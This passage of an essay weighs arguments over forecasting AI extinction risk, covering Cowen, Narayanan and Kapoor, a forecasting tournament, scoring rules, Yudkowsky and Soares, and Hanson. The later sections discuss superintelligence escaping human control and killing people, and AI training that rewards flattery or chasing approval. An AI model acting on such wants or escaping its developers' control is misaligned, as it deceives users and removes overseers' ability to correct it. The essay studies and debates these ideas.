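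Since then, as Alexander (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI have issued warnings in which they suggest that developers coordinate to slow progress. Suggesting coordination is very different from agreeing to it, and Cowen's doubts were about agreements between countries. But it is harder now than in 2023 to say that nobody with influence over the pace of AI wants to slow it.

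### The burden of proof

Cowen gave other reasons for doubting that AI would destroy the world, both before and after he argued from agnosticism. In an interview from before GPT-4's release, excerpted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said that AI was a predictive language model that "doesn't think" and could not act on the physical world in the way it would need to. By the end of 2025, he had given up much of his low opinion of AI but still doubted that it would cause extinction. He told his producer in Conversations with Tyler (2025) that he had called OpenAI's o3 model artificial general intelligence (AGI) and had at least half meant it.

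By then Cowen was mostly arguing about the burden of proof. He had already told the economist Russ Roberts that the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give up freedom to reduce a risk that was far from certain (Cowen, 2023, *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*). In the 2025 conversation he complained that they still refused to submit their arguments to peer review, and said he had offered to referee papers for free. He cited climate science as a model, saying that peer review had confirmed that the planet is warming but had made the claim that the costs are going up look much weaker. He added that neither market prices nor most superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions, supported the worriers.

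This fits poorly with his 2023 essay, where he thought that prolonged argument about AI gave people an illusion of predictability. A peer-reviewed literature is also prolonged argument, and if nobody can foresee such futures, referees can't either. He might reply that referees could at least find the weak steps. That is fair, but he would then be accepting that the arguments are worth examining on their merits.

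Expert opinion also supports him less than his remarks suggest. Alexander's 2026 essay cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half of them gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. An agnostic who dismisses the researchers' estimates because they don't know either would have to dismiss the superforecasters' estimates for the same reason.

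In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Cowen again appealed to markets, this time in reply to the journalist Tom Chivers. Chivers had explained that he did not bet against the stock market because he thought AI would most likely make the economy boom, and he would lose the bet. He thought AI might also kill everyone, but then winning would be pointless. Cowen answered that people worried about AI could keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, contracts that pay out if prices fall below a set level. He argued that most bad scenarios would include a period of visible catastrophe in which they could collect the money. Since hardly any of them buy the options, he suspects that deep down they don't expect things to be so bad.

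Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic and had paid off well. One tip was to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Buying them is consistent with their views if they expect rapid growth before any disaster. Cowen's argument also requires the disaster to come slowly enough for investors to profit, which is a specific prediction about a future he says nobody can foresee. Even if he is right about the worriers, he has learned only how firmly they hold their beliefs, not whether the beliefs are true.

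Cowen does make firm predictions where he trusts his models. Fortune (2026) reports that he told a conference in May that AI "will not bring mass unemployment". He had said the same to Roberts in February (Hoover Institution, 2026), explaining that economists have decent models of prices and trade but much worse models of politics. His biggest worry, he said, was that AI would change governance "in ways that are hard to predict". In March he wrote in *The AI arms race* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that the government with the most powerful AI might itself become the villain, and that he wanted some precaution alongside acceleration.

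Here Cowen treats unpredictability as a reason for concern. Nobody has a tested model of superintelligence either, so by the same reasoning superintelligence ought to worry him at least as much as politics does. He could answer that many governments have gone bad and no machine has ever wiped out its makers, but then he would be relying on a reference class again.

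## The case against using such forecasts in public policy

Cowen could decline to estimate the chance of extinction because he was only giving his opinion, but a government that restricts people has to give them reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor build on this difference in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July 2024. Advocates of restricting AI were citing estimates of the chance that it would wipe out humanity, and a figure such as 10% over a few decades would make the issue a top priority for any government. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these estimates is well enough supported to justify a restriction.

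### What a state owes the people it restricts

A forecast used to justify a law must be explained, unlike published odds for the Kentucky Derby, which people are free to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a probability must therefore be able to explain it to the public, which they can do only if the forecaster has explained it to them. The explanation matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly. Their example is a restriction on open releases, in which a developer publishes an AI model for anyone to download and modify. Companies that depend on such models would have to make a sacrifice to prevent a danger they may not believe in.

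A probability alone does not justify a policy. They point out that if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. They do not object to using such forecasts in academic research or in a company's private decisions.

The principle is less one-sided than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A government that permits a dangerous technology exposes people to it, and those people might reasonably reject the belief that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That rule is natural for the freedom to publish, but less obvious for the freedom to do something that might kill bystanders. The two sides dispute whether AI is that dangerous, so the principle can't settle the matter without some evidence about the risk.

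### Past cases, theory and judgement

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can point to similar past cases, derive the probability from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction by AI.

An insurer may use past cases to compare a driver with others in the same city or of the same age. The choice of comparison group, or reference class, might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice matters more in politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, notes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. He thinks such comparisons are useful even for events that look unique. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction by AI is far more unusual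 than any of Tetlock's examples. Forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts depends on their energy, which lets them estimate how often large ones occur, even though nobody has ever seen one. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is attempts to estimate how much computing human-level AI would need, assuming it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than anything in the asteroid model, and it has no bearing on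 whether people would lose control of AI.

Plentiful data are little help without a theory of how far a trend extends. A study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks found a regular relationship between the size of a death toll and its frequency. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extended that trend to the death of the whole human race and calculated a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking the figure seriously, because the trend held over three orders of magnitude and the calculation extended it over seven more. If the line curved down very slightly, the answer would be at least a thousand times smaller.

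As one reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out, asteroid forecasts also have a baseline that AI forecasts lack. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody does anything, and governments can then decide whether to pay for deflecting the asteroid. Nobody can make the same estimate for AI, because without human action there would be no AI, and companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. An estimate of extinction by AI therefore includes a guess about how people will respond to the danger, and it doesn't show how much any particular law would reduce the risk.

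The remaining basis for these forecasts is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates based on it "feelings dressed up as numbers", but they accept that people sometimes judge well without being able to explain how. They examined the most careful exercise they knew of to see how useful judgement could be here.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to run, held the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics.

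Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams to refine them and write out their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Because they could not wait until 2100 to check the forecasts, they used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored better the closer the prediction was. The hope is that if everyone is looking for the truth, finding it is the best way to predict what the others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works when there is hardly any evidence. They add that participants in any future tournament could easily copy the published results.

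One question asked for the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. The estimates were:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| High estimate (75th percentile) | 12% | 1% |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Low estimate (25th percentile) | 0.25% | Too close to zero to read off the chart |

The high estimate among the experts is at least a hundred times the low estimate among the superforecasters. The medians also come from groups of different sizes, since 88 superforecasters but only 29 AI experts answered this question.

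A factor of a hundred matters enormously in a cost-benefit analysis that multiplies each outcome by its probability. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction counts as 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% chance as 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the larger figure could seem to justify stopping AI development. If the analysis also counts all the people who would never be born, even a minute probability of extinction outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

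Discussion did not narrow the gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried the others were about the long run. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result was likely to embarrass them.

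The experts' median may also depend on who took part. Readers of the full report noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a similar bias among AI researchers generally, who often enter the field because they believe AI can change the world.

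The wording of a question can matter even more. The organisers surveyed college graduates, who gave a median of 2% for extinction by AI when asked for a percentage. In a follow-up survey, as titotal recounts, they saw examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and completed the phrase "1 in X". Their median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The examples may account for some of the drop, and one of the Institute's employees thought the tournament's participants would be less suggestible than the public. But if the participants' answers fell by a factor of only 600, a thousandth of the factor for the graduates, the 3% would become 0.005%.

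### Why a good record proves so little

The spread of estimates shows that many of the forecasters must be badly wrong, but some could still be right. A government might hope to pick them out by their records. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary records can't do this, using a common measure of accuracy called the logarithmic score. A forecaster who gives an event probability *p* scores

- ln *p* if the event happens;
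- ln (1 − *p*) if it does not.

Zero is a perfect score, and lower is worse. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 80% scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, if it rains and ln 0.2, or −1.61, if it stays dry.

Suppose that forecasters F and G both know the true probability of everything, but G never gives a figure below 1%. If an event has a true chance of one in a million, G's estimate is ten thousand times too high. Yet when the event doesn't happen, as will almost always be the case, F scores about zero and G scores −0.01. A single dry day after a forecast of an 80% chance of rain lowers a forecaster's score as much as 160 of G's errors.

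Narayanan and Kapoor then ask how many forecasts it would take before F almost certainly had the better average. They assume that F and G answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their rough calculation goes like this:

1. G's minimum makes a difference on only 1 question in 100.
2. On those questions, F's average advantage is of the order of 0.01.
3. Over all questions, the advantage is therefore of the order of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001.
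4. Luck moves each score by about 0.3, and moves the average of *N* scores by about 0.3/√*N*.
5. At 100 million forecasts, luck moves the average by only 0.00003, which is small enough for F's advantage to show.

They put the number at about a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure, which uses the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome.

They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare risks. That is too strong, because the figure of a hundred million questions depends on their assumptions. If F and G answered the same questions, luck would affect their scores equally wherever they agreed, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question were about an event with a true chance of one in a million, a few hundred would be enough. G, who gives each event a 1% chance, would expect about three in 300 questions,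 and if G were right, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Rare events reveal so little about a forecaster mainly because chance variation in the results for common events obscures them. But testing people who forecast extinction by AI would require hundreds of separate questions about rare events that call for the same kind of judgement, and no one knows what those would be, because extinction by AI has no reference class.

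Narayanan and Kapoor say the logarithmic score has the opposite flaw when people guess too low. A forecaster who gives no chance to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later forecast can make up for it. They think this encourages forecasters who have only a vague range in mind to report a figure near the top of it. Someone who thinks the probability is equally likely to be one in a million or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. But that person should also bet as if the probability were 0.5%, so the score hardly distorts the forecast.

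The tournament's records also don't help in choosing whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on the questions settled so far and how worried they were about the long run.

### In defence of the numbers

Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament's data and later joined the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people can't avoid forecasting. Anyone who calls a risk "negligible" is also making an estimate, and the word is as vague as Cowen's "distant". One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples supports her. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They tell the story to show that people interpret the same number in very different ways. But if Khan had said only that she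 was an optimist, nobody would have known that she thought the chance of doom was as high as 15%.

Hickman also thinks that numbers help people find out why they disagree. She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who gave such an attack a 1% chance, would then raise the estimate of extinction to one in a thousand, while the worrier, who gave the attack an 80% chance, would raise it only to 10.2%.

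The sceptic's numbers contradict each other. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, gives a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction by this route alone, ten times the sceptic's original estimate for all routes. The error helps her case in one way, because no one could have caught it if the sceptic had used only words. It also shows how easily people can write down precise probabilities without thinking them through.

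Her real example is the war in Ukraine. In December 2021, after about a hundred people had answered, Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade before 2023. This rose to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, while some commentators were still telling readers that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on February 24. This is good evidence that a crowd can forecast an unusual event. However, countries have often invaded their neighbours, troops were visibly gathering, and forecasters learned the answer within three months. People forecasting extinction by AI have none of these advantages. Narayanan and Kapoor also never denied that forecasters do well in geopolitics.

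The economist Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, makes a more modest case in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says that participants in congressional hearings on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but hardly anyone states how large. He argues that publishing estimates gives people something definite to disagree with, even if all the estimates are wrong. He concedes that researchers do not yet know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that policymakers will find it hard to rely on a "black box number" without an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him on that last point.

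### Caution without a number

The 2024 essay rejects the numerical forecasts and also says governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which it calls unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Several readers objected that this is a forecast too. If nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone that they would increase the risk. Placing the burden of proof on the people who want restrictions answers part of this objection, since a government may then have to leave AI unrestricted without knowing that it is safe. But the claim that restrictions would increase the risk still needs its own evidence.

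People can also argue for caution without giving a probability. The professor in *Erewhon* did so, and so did the Center for AI Safety in its short public statement on the risk of extinction, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "admirably blunt" although they disagree with it. They say they would agree that managing the transition safely should be a global priority if they believed, in its full sense, the Metaculus forecast of a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The forecasters, however, defined this by performance in graduate exams, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as nearly irrelevant to AI's effects on the world. So a forecast about capabilities could lead Narayanan and Kapoor to support a good deal of caution, without anyone having to estimate the chance of extinction.

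A restrictive policy still fails their principle of legitimacy if its supporters drop the number, because reasonable people can reject a frightening story about machines as easily as a figure of 10%. One reader gave an example much like Alexander's starship, in which people would expect the government to keep newly landed aliens apart from the population. That seems right, but everyone could see the aliens. The case for AI risk lacks evidence that both sides accept, and a probability would not supply it. The legitimacy argument therefore counts against coercion on disputed grounds, with or without numbers, but has little force against caution that restricts nobody, such as funding research.

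### What they have argued since

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their critique in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They now say that the effects of policies are as uncertain as the risks, in direction as well as size, which partly answers their readers' objection. They want governments to prefer measures that do no harm even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Some of their own advice fails this test. They recommend cautiously encouraging open releases as part of a wider plan to help society withstand shocks, but admit that this might make a superintelligence harder to control.

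Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish two kinds of uncertain risk. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it depends on events that have not happened yet, and more study is unlikely to remove the doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor put an AI catastrophe caused by unintended goals in the same category as the asteroid. They call it "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The comparison doesn't support ignoring the risk, since astronomers tracked YR4 because they did not know whether it would hit.

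In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that by "normal" they mean AI will spread through society gradually and under human control, as other major technologies did, not that it will be predictable. *AI is not normal technology* questions the inference from gradual effects to continuity with the past. By comparing AI to earlier technologies, Narayanan and Kapoor are choosing a reference class, after arguing that extinction by AI has none. They acknowledged in 2024 that history can teach general lessons without yielding probabilities, but a general lesson from electricity is still weak evidence about machines smarter than people.

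In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (May 2026) argued that AI's unpredictability could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release. He thought AI had so far affected the economy much as a normal technology would, but was abnormal in having dangers that emerge without warning, even to its developers.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the Knight Institute. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on undemonstrated harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. This position is milder than their 2024 advice. They say that precaution is sometimes warranted, regard American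 chip export controls as a modest step, and think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time to prepare.

Their case against stronger restrictions now depends more on a forecast of their own than on the weakness of other people's. They expect that restrictions would keep dangerous capabilities out of general circulation for a few months at most, because freely available models follow closely behind the best ones. Anyone can check this forecast against model release dates, which they can't do with an estimate of extinction by 2100.

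## Is the danger predictable after all, or is it only fear of the future?

Cowen, Narayanan and Kapoor all doubt that anyone can forecast whether AI will wipe out humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, think this is one of the few things about AI that people can forecast. In September 2025 they published a book whose title is their forecast, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Robin Hanson replied in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) that their argument gives us as much reason to fear our own descendants as to fear AI.

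### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with much of what Cowen says. In their introduction, quoted in *Book Review*, they say it is very difficult to predict when things will happen, who will do them and in what order. They call these predictions hard calls, and think competent forecasters can tell them from easy ones. It is a fairly easy call, for instance, that somebody will eventually do anything the laws of physics allow. It is also easy to predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose, though nobody can say which numbers will come up. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, calls this passage one of the book's strongest. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their own easy call is that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it.

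In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how an AI's success can be predictable even when its actions are not. Nobody can predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish without playing at least as well as it does, but anyone can predict that it will beat them. Similarly, as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to foresee, but it becomes easier to foresee that it will achieve its goals. Vinge thought that human forecasting fails once such minds exist, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think it fails only for the details.

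This may seem odd, since the moves of a chess game determine its result. The argument is that a stronger player knows more about what follows from the rules. When such a player makes a move that surprises you, it is probably better than it looks, even if you can't see why.

The chess example is also a good answer to Cowen, because Stockfish is very likely to win even though any particular sequence of moves by which it might win is extremely unlikely.

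However, everybody knows what Stockfish is trying to do. Yudkowsky had noticed how much this matters in an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, where he wrote that he could predict the outcome of a game between the chess champion Garry Kasparov and a weaker opponent because he knew Kasparov's goals. If Kasparov had secretly wanted to lose, a spectator who knew only how good he was would have made the wrong prediction. The chess analogy therefore supports the claim that a superintelligence will get what it wants, but it has no bearing on whether people will survive that outcome.

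### From unknown wants to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can know what a superintelligence will want, and they use this ignorance as a premise. They say that training selects for behaviour but does not determine the motives behind it. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about red barns, bright colours, smooth movements of its arm or approving looks from its owner, and most likely it would have a mixture of such preferences. Any of these would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behaviour if the AI became much smarter and had more options.

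Their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more offspring, yet few people want as many children as possible. In an online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares asked whether people would pay a dollar to have a million children born next year, each carrying one of their chromosomes. This would spread a person's genes about as widely as having 43,000 children. (They say 21,739, but a child gets only 23 of its 46 chromosomes from each parent.) Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9% said no. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, partly because the offer in its scenario came from "a shady superbeing" in an alley.

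*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also on the book's website, explains how such a gap could arise in an AI. To hoard nuts as part of a plan to have descendants, a squirrel would need to understand winter, hunger and mating. Squirrels evolved a bare urge to hoard nuts instead, because it gets them through the winter without that understanding. Developers train AI systems by gradient descent, which makes a long series of small adjustments towards better scores. This process likewise strengthens whatever drive is easiest to produce and works at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares think it has given chatbots an urge to flatter people.

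The other half of the argument is that most of the things an AI might want would give it no reason to keep people alive. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* argues that a superintelligence could design minds that are more varied than ours and use less energy. People would then die as a side effect when it used the world for something else. Optimists often suggest that an AI might keep us because it likes art and people make art. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of reasoning a common mistake. They give the example of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that an AI that valued simplicity would love humans because they are so good at simplifying things.

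This argument refutes the hope that people will be useful to an AI. It doesn't apply to an AI that cares even slightly about people for their own sake, since nothing else would satisfy that want. So Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that training is very unlikely to produce such an AI.

### Whether the lottery is fair

Even if nobody can tell what a superintelligence will want, and most of the things it could want would be fatal, it doesn't follow that it will probably want something fatal. We can predict that a lottery ticket will lose because we know that nearly all tickets lose and that the draw is fair. If a friend had rigged the draw in our favour, we could infer very little from the number of losing tickets.

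So the argument also needs the premise that training does little to favour the rare wants that people could survive. Yudkowsky has sometimes written as if a premise of this sort hardly needed defending. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he predicts that aliens would have no sense of humour. He calls this an "antiprediction" because, although it sounds like a specific claim about aliens, he is only saying that a point in the space of possible minds will fall outside the narrow region that contains humour. But that is likely only if the process that produces aliens doesn't favour that region. This assumption again relies on the principle of indifference, now applied to minds, and has the same weakness.

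Suppose an AI could end up with any of a million sets of wants, only one of which leaves room for people. If training is equally likely to produce each set, humanity has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. If training makes the friendly set a million times likelier than each of the others, the chance is about 50%. An effect that large is not absurd, since readable English makes up far less than a millionth of all possible strings of letters, yet trained language models produce it almost every time.

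Yudkowsky and Soares make a serious argument that people can't check what an AI wants the way they can check whether a sentence is English. They say the training data do not clearly distinguish doing what is helpful from doing what makes people say it was helpful, so training could reward both equally. If they are right, training makes some outcomes more likely than others, though developers can't tell which. But this is a claim to know something about training, so it needs evidence.

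In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about the book of the same name, the computer scientist Aaronson calls the orthogonality thesis a crucial underpinning of the book's case. According to this thesis, nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. It is a good reply to someone who expects a clever enough machine to be kind automatically. However, it concerns only which minds are possible, so it can't show that training will produce an unkind one.

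### How unpredictable the wants are

Some readers deny that evolution's results were so hard to foresee. Falk Lieder, commenting on a repost of Hanson's review, argued that a liking for ice cream was predictable. Animals need some way to detect good food, and their detectors check only a few features, which was enough for the foods their ancestors met. A new food that was sweet and fatty was therefore likely to set the detectors off. If similar reasoning works for AI, developers could predict many of its unintended preferences and prevent them, or at least keep AI away from situations that trigger them.

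Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, thought this worked for ice cream but not for poetry, monasticism, chess or the peacock's tail. He conceded that Lieder's account might tell us that training will misfire, but doubted that it could tell us how. Knowing that much would only partly support Yudkowsky and Soares, because surprising results aren't always dangerous. Natural selection led to poetry and chess, which are harmless, and an AI's goals might be equally surprising without leading it to kill anyone.

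Yudkowsky and Soares also cast some doubt on their own premise when they say that AI systems have learned to do whatever earns a thumbs-up, "just as theory has predicted for decades". If so, theorists correctly predicted something about what AI systems would want. The prediction was unwelcome, and it doesn't show what such a drive would turn into in a superintelligence, but it does suggest that what AI systems want is less random than the argument requires.

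Others think natural selection is the wrong comparison. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues that training a model for a task is more like selective breeding. A third commenter on Hanson's review quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who points out that breeders wanted friendly dogs and mostly got them by not letting aggressive dogs breed. Companies also want friendly AI systems and rush to correct any that misbehave in public. This makes AI systems more likely to have friendly wants than if their wants were picked at random, though nobody knows by how much. The comparison is limited because no breeder has ever had to deal with a dog cleverer than its owner. House cats, which Boudry counts as only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates, may be a better guide to an AI that has escaped its developers' control.

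### Fear of our own descendants

Hanson thinks that people who fear AI mostly fear change. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he says that in four decades among futurists he has watched audiences lose their vague optimism as soon as somebody describes a distant future in plausible detail. In his view, ChatGPT gave the whole public a similar glimpse of the future. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming, and that progress happened partly because they didn't.

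This idea that ignorance keeps people calm does not fit well with his essay for Quillette, published at about the same time, which says that ignorance of future AI inflames people's fears. Perhaps he means that people are most afraid when they can see that something strange is coming but not what it is. That is plausible, but it only explains why people are afraid. AI could still be dangerous even if people fear it for bad reasons.

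Hanson's better argument is about value drift, the gradual change of a society's values until its ancestors would no longer share them. Anthropologists have found that people can adopt a great variety of values. Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed at rates that roughly track those of technology and the economy. Hanson expects those rates to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, people alive today could share the world with stronger human descendants who want very different things.

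Hanson had said much the same in 2012, in a reply to the researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (reprinted in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*). They had warned that machines superior to us in science, charisma and strategy might incidentally destroy what we value. Hanson quoted the warning with "descendants" in place of "machines", to show that it did not depend on AI. The person who reprinted the reply objected that we could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our descendant, and that somebody has to show that AI systems resemble descendants in the ways that matter.

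Hanson's review of the book makes the same substitution. He divides all the future creatures that selection or training will have changed into a small "us" and a big "them". We can't predict what they will want, and they will be much stronger than we are, so by the book's reasoning they will kill us, even if they are human. Hardly anyone thinks that we must prevent our great-grandchildren from existing, so Hanson concludes that the argument proves far too much.

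The argument does prove too much if its only premise is that we can't predict what AIs will want, because we can't predict what our great-grandchildren will want either. But Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on a claim about where wants come from, and we know far more about this for our great-grandchildren than for AIs. Our great-grandchildren will have human brains, and human parents will raise them. A reader of the review compared the difference to the one between changes an engineer makes to a car and random changes. Hanson could answer that nobody designs cultural change either.

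### Speed, range and force

Some people who have argued with Hanson say that AI is different because it may change faster than people do. He replies that human culture will also change fast, and that he doesn't see why the number of years should matter. He suggests judging the amount of change relative to the events that the creatures involved live through. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would fit a thousand years of experience into one of ours, so it might not find its own values changing quickly.

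That is a fair point about the value of the far future, but not about the safety of people alive now. If values take ten thousand years to change beyond recognition, nobody has to face the result in old age. Hanson's own account of conflict between generations depends on how many years the change takes, because fast change makes very different generations overlap.

Others say that what AI systems want can vary more widely than what people want. Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, and that an AI need not have them. Hanson sees much less difference because he thinks that culture makes people very pliable, and that companies will design AI systems to fill roles that people have filled.

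In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson argued his case to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz by listing changes that would upset our ancestors, such as no longer worshipping their gods or deferring to their elders. Mowshowitz answered that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, and that something about how people adapt has stayed consistent. If he is right, human values have not drifted very far in four thousand years. An AI's values might drift much further during training, or they might not, since the AI would learn from what people have written. Nobody has yet measured how far human values have drifted and compared that with the range of values an AI could have.

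The most important difference may be that younger generations seldom kill older ones. In Quillette, Hanson says working adults could kill all the retirees and take their property. He thinks kindness does less to stop them than law, fear of disapproval, and the worry that a second revolution might target those who carried out the first. He expects AI systems to face similar restraints. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, objects that Hanson too readily assumes such restraints would still bind AI systems that held most of the hard power. Workers, unlike AI systems, also expect to retire one day, which gives them a reason to keep retirees safe.

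### If human values drift too

Carlsmith grants, for the sake of argument, that human values would drift until our descendants built a world we would find worthless. He thinks anyone who cares whether the future is good should therefore try to steer it more. Hanson has pointed out that it is inconsistent to fear strange machines but not strange descendants, though people who do could resolve the inconsistency by worrying about both.

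Hanson often asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't control our values. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test, because almost everyone is glad to exist with the values they have. If we accidentally created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad that we had not interfered. He would rather ask whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad. Perhaps Aristotle, after hearing the arguments against slavery, would agree that preventing its abolition would have been a mistake. But Hanson denies that arguments did much to change people's values. If the Greeks would still be horrified by our values after hearing the arguments, it is hard to see why we should let our own values drift as theirs did.

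Carlsmith also does not accept that steering amounts to brainwashing. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally. Someone who diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who has different values, has not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Still, Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling future people, and he thinks that those who worry about AI should take that discomfort seriously.

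The discomfort has practical grounds. In his 2012 reply, Hanson called people "value totalitarians" if they would hold back progress until they were sure of controlling their descendants' values. He pointed out that every team building AI would have to use approved values, or the first to succeed would have to stop the rest. Either would take an alarming concentration of power, though he admitted the idea deserved consideration. In Lantz's paraphrase of a talk between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace, Hanson prefers a future in which very strange descendants spread across the galaxies to one in which a controlled civilisation stays at home and slowly decays. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* thought Hanson was giving up early, since humanity could spend more than ten of the next billion years thinking about value drift before allowing it.

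Garfinkel doubts that people have ever had much control over the future to lose. Nobody who lived ten thousand years ago decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that states, slavery and epidemic disease would follow. As long as there is strong competition or a lot of random drift, he says, no generation really gets to choose the future. He allows that some groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence. He also thinks that technological and economic changes mattered more than drifting values. Without them, he estimates, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC.

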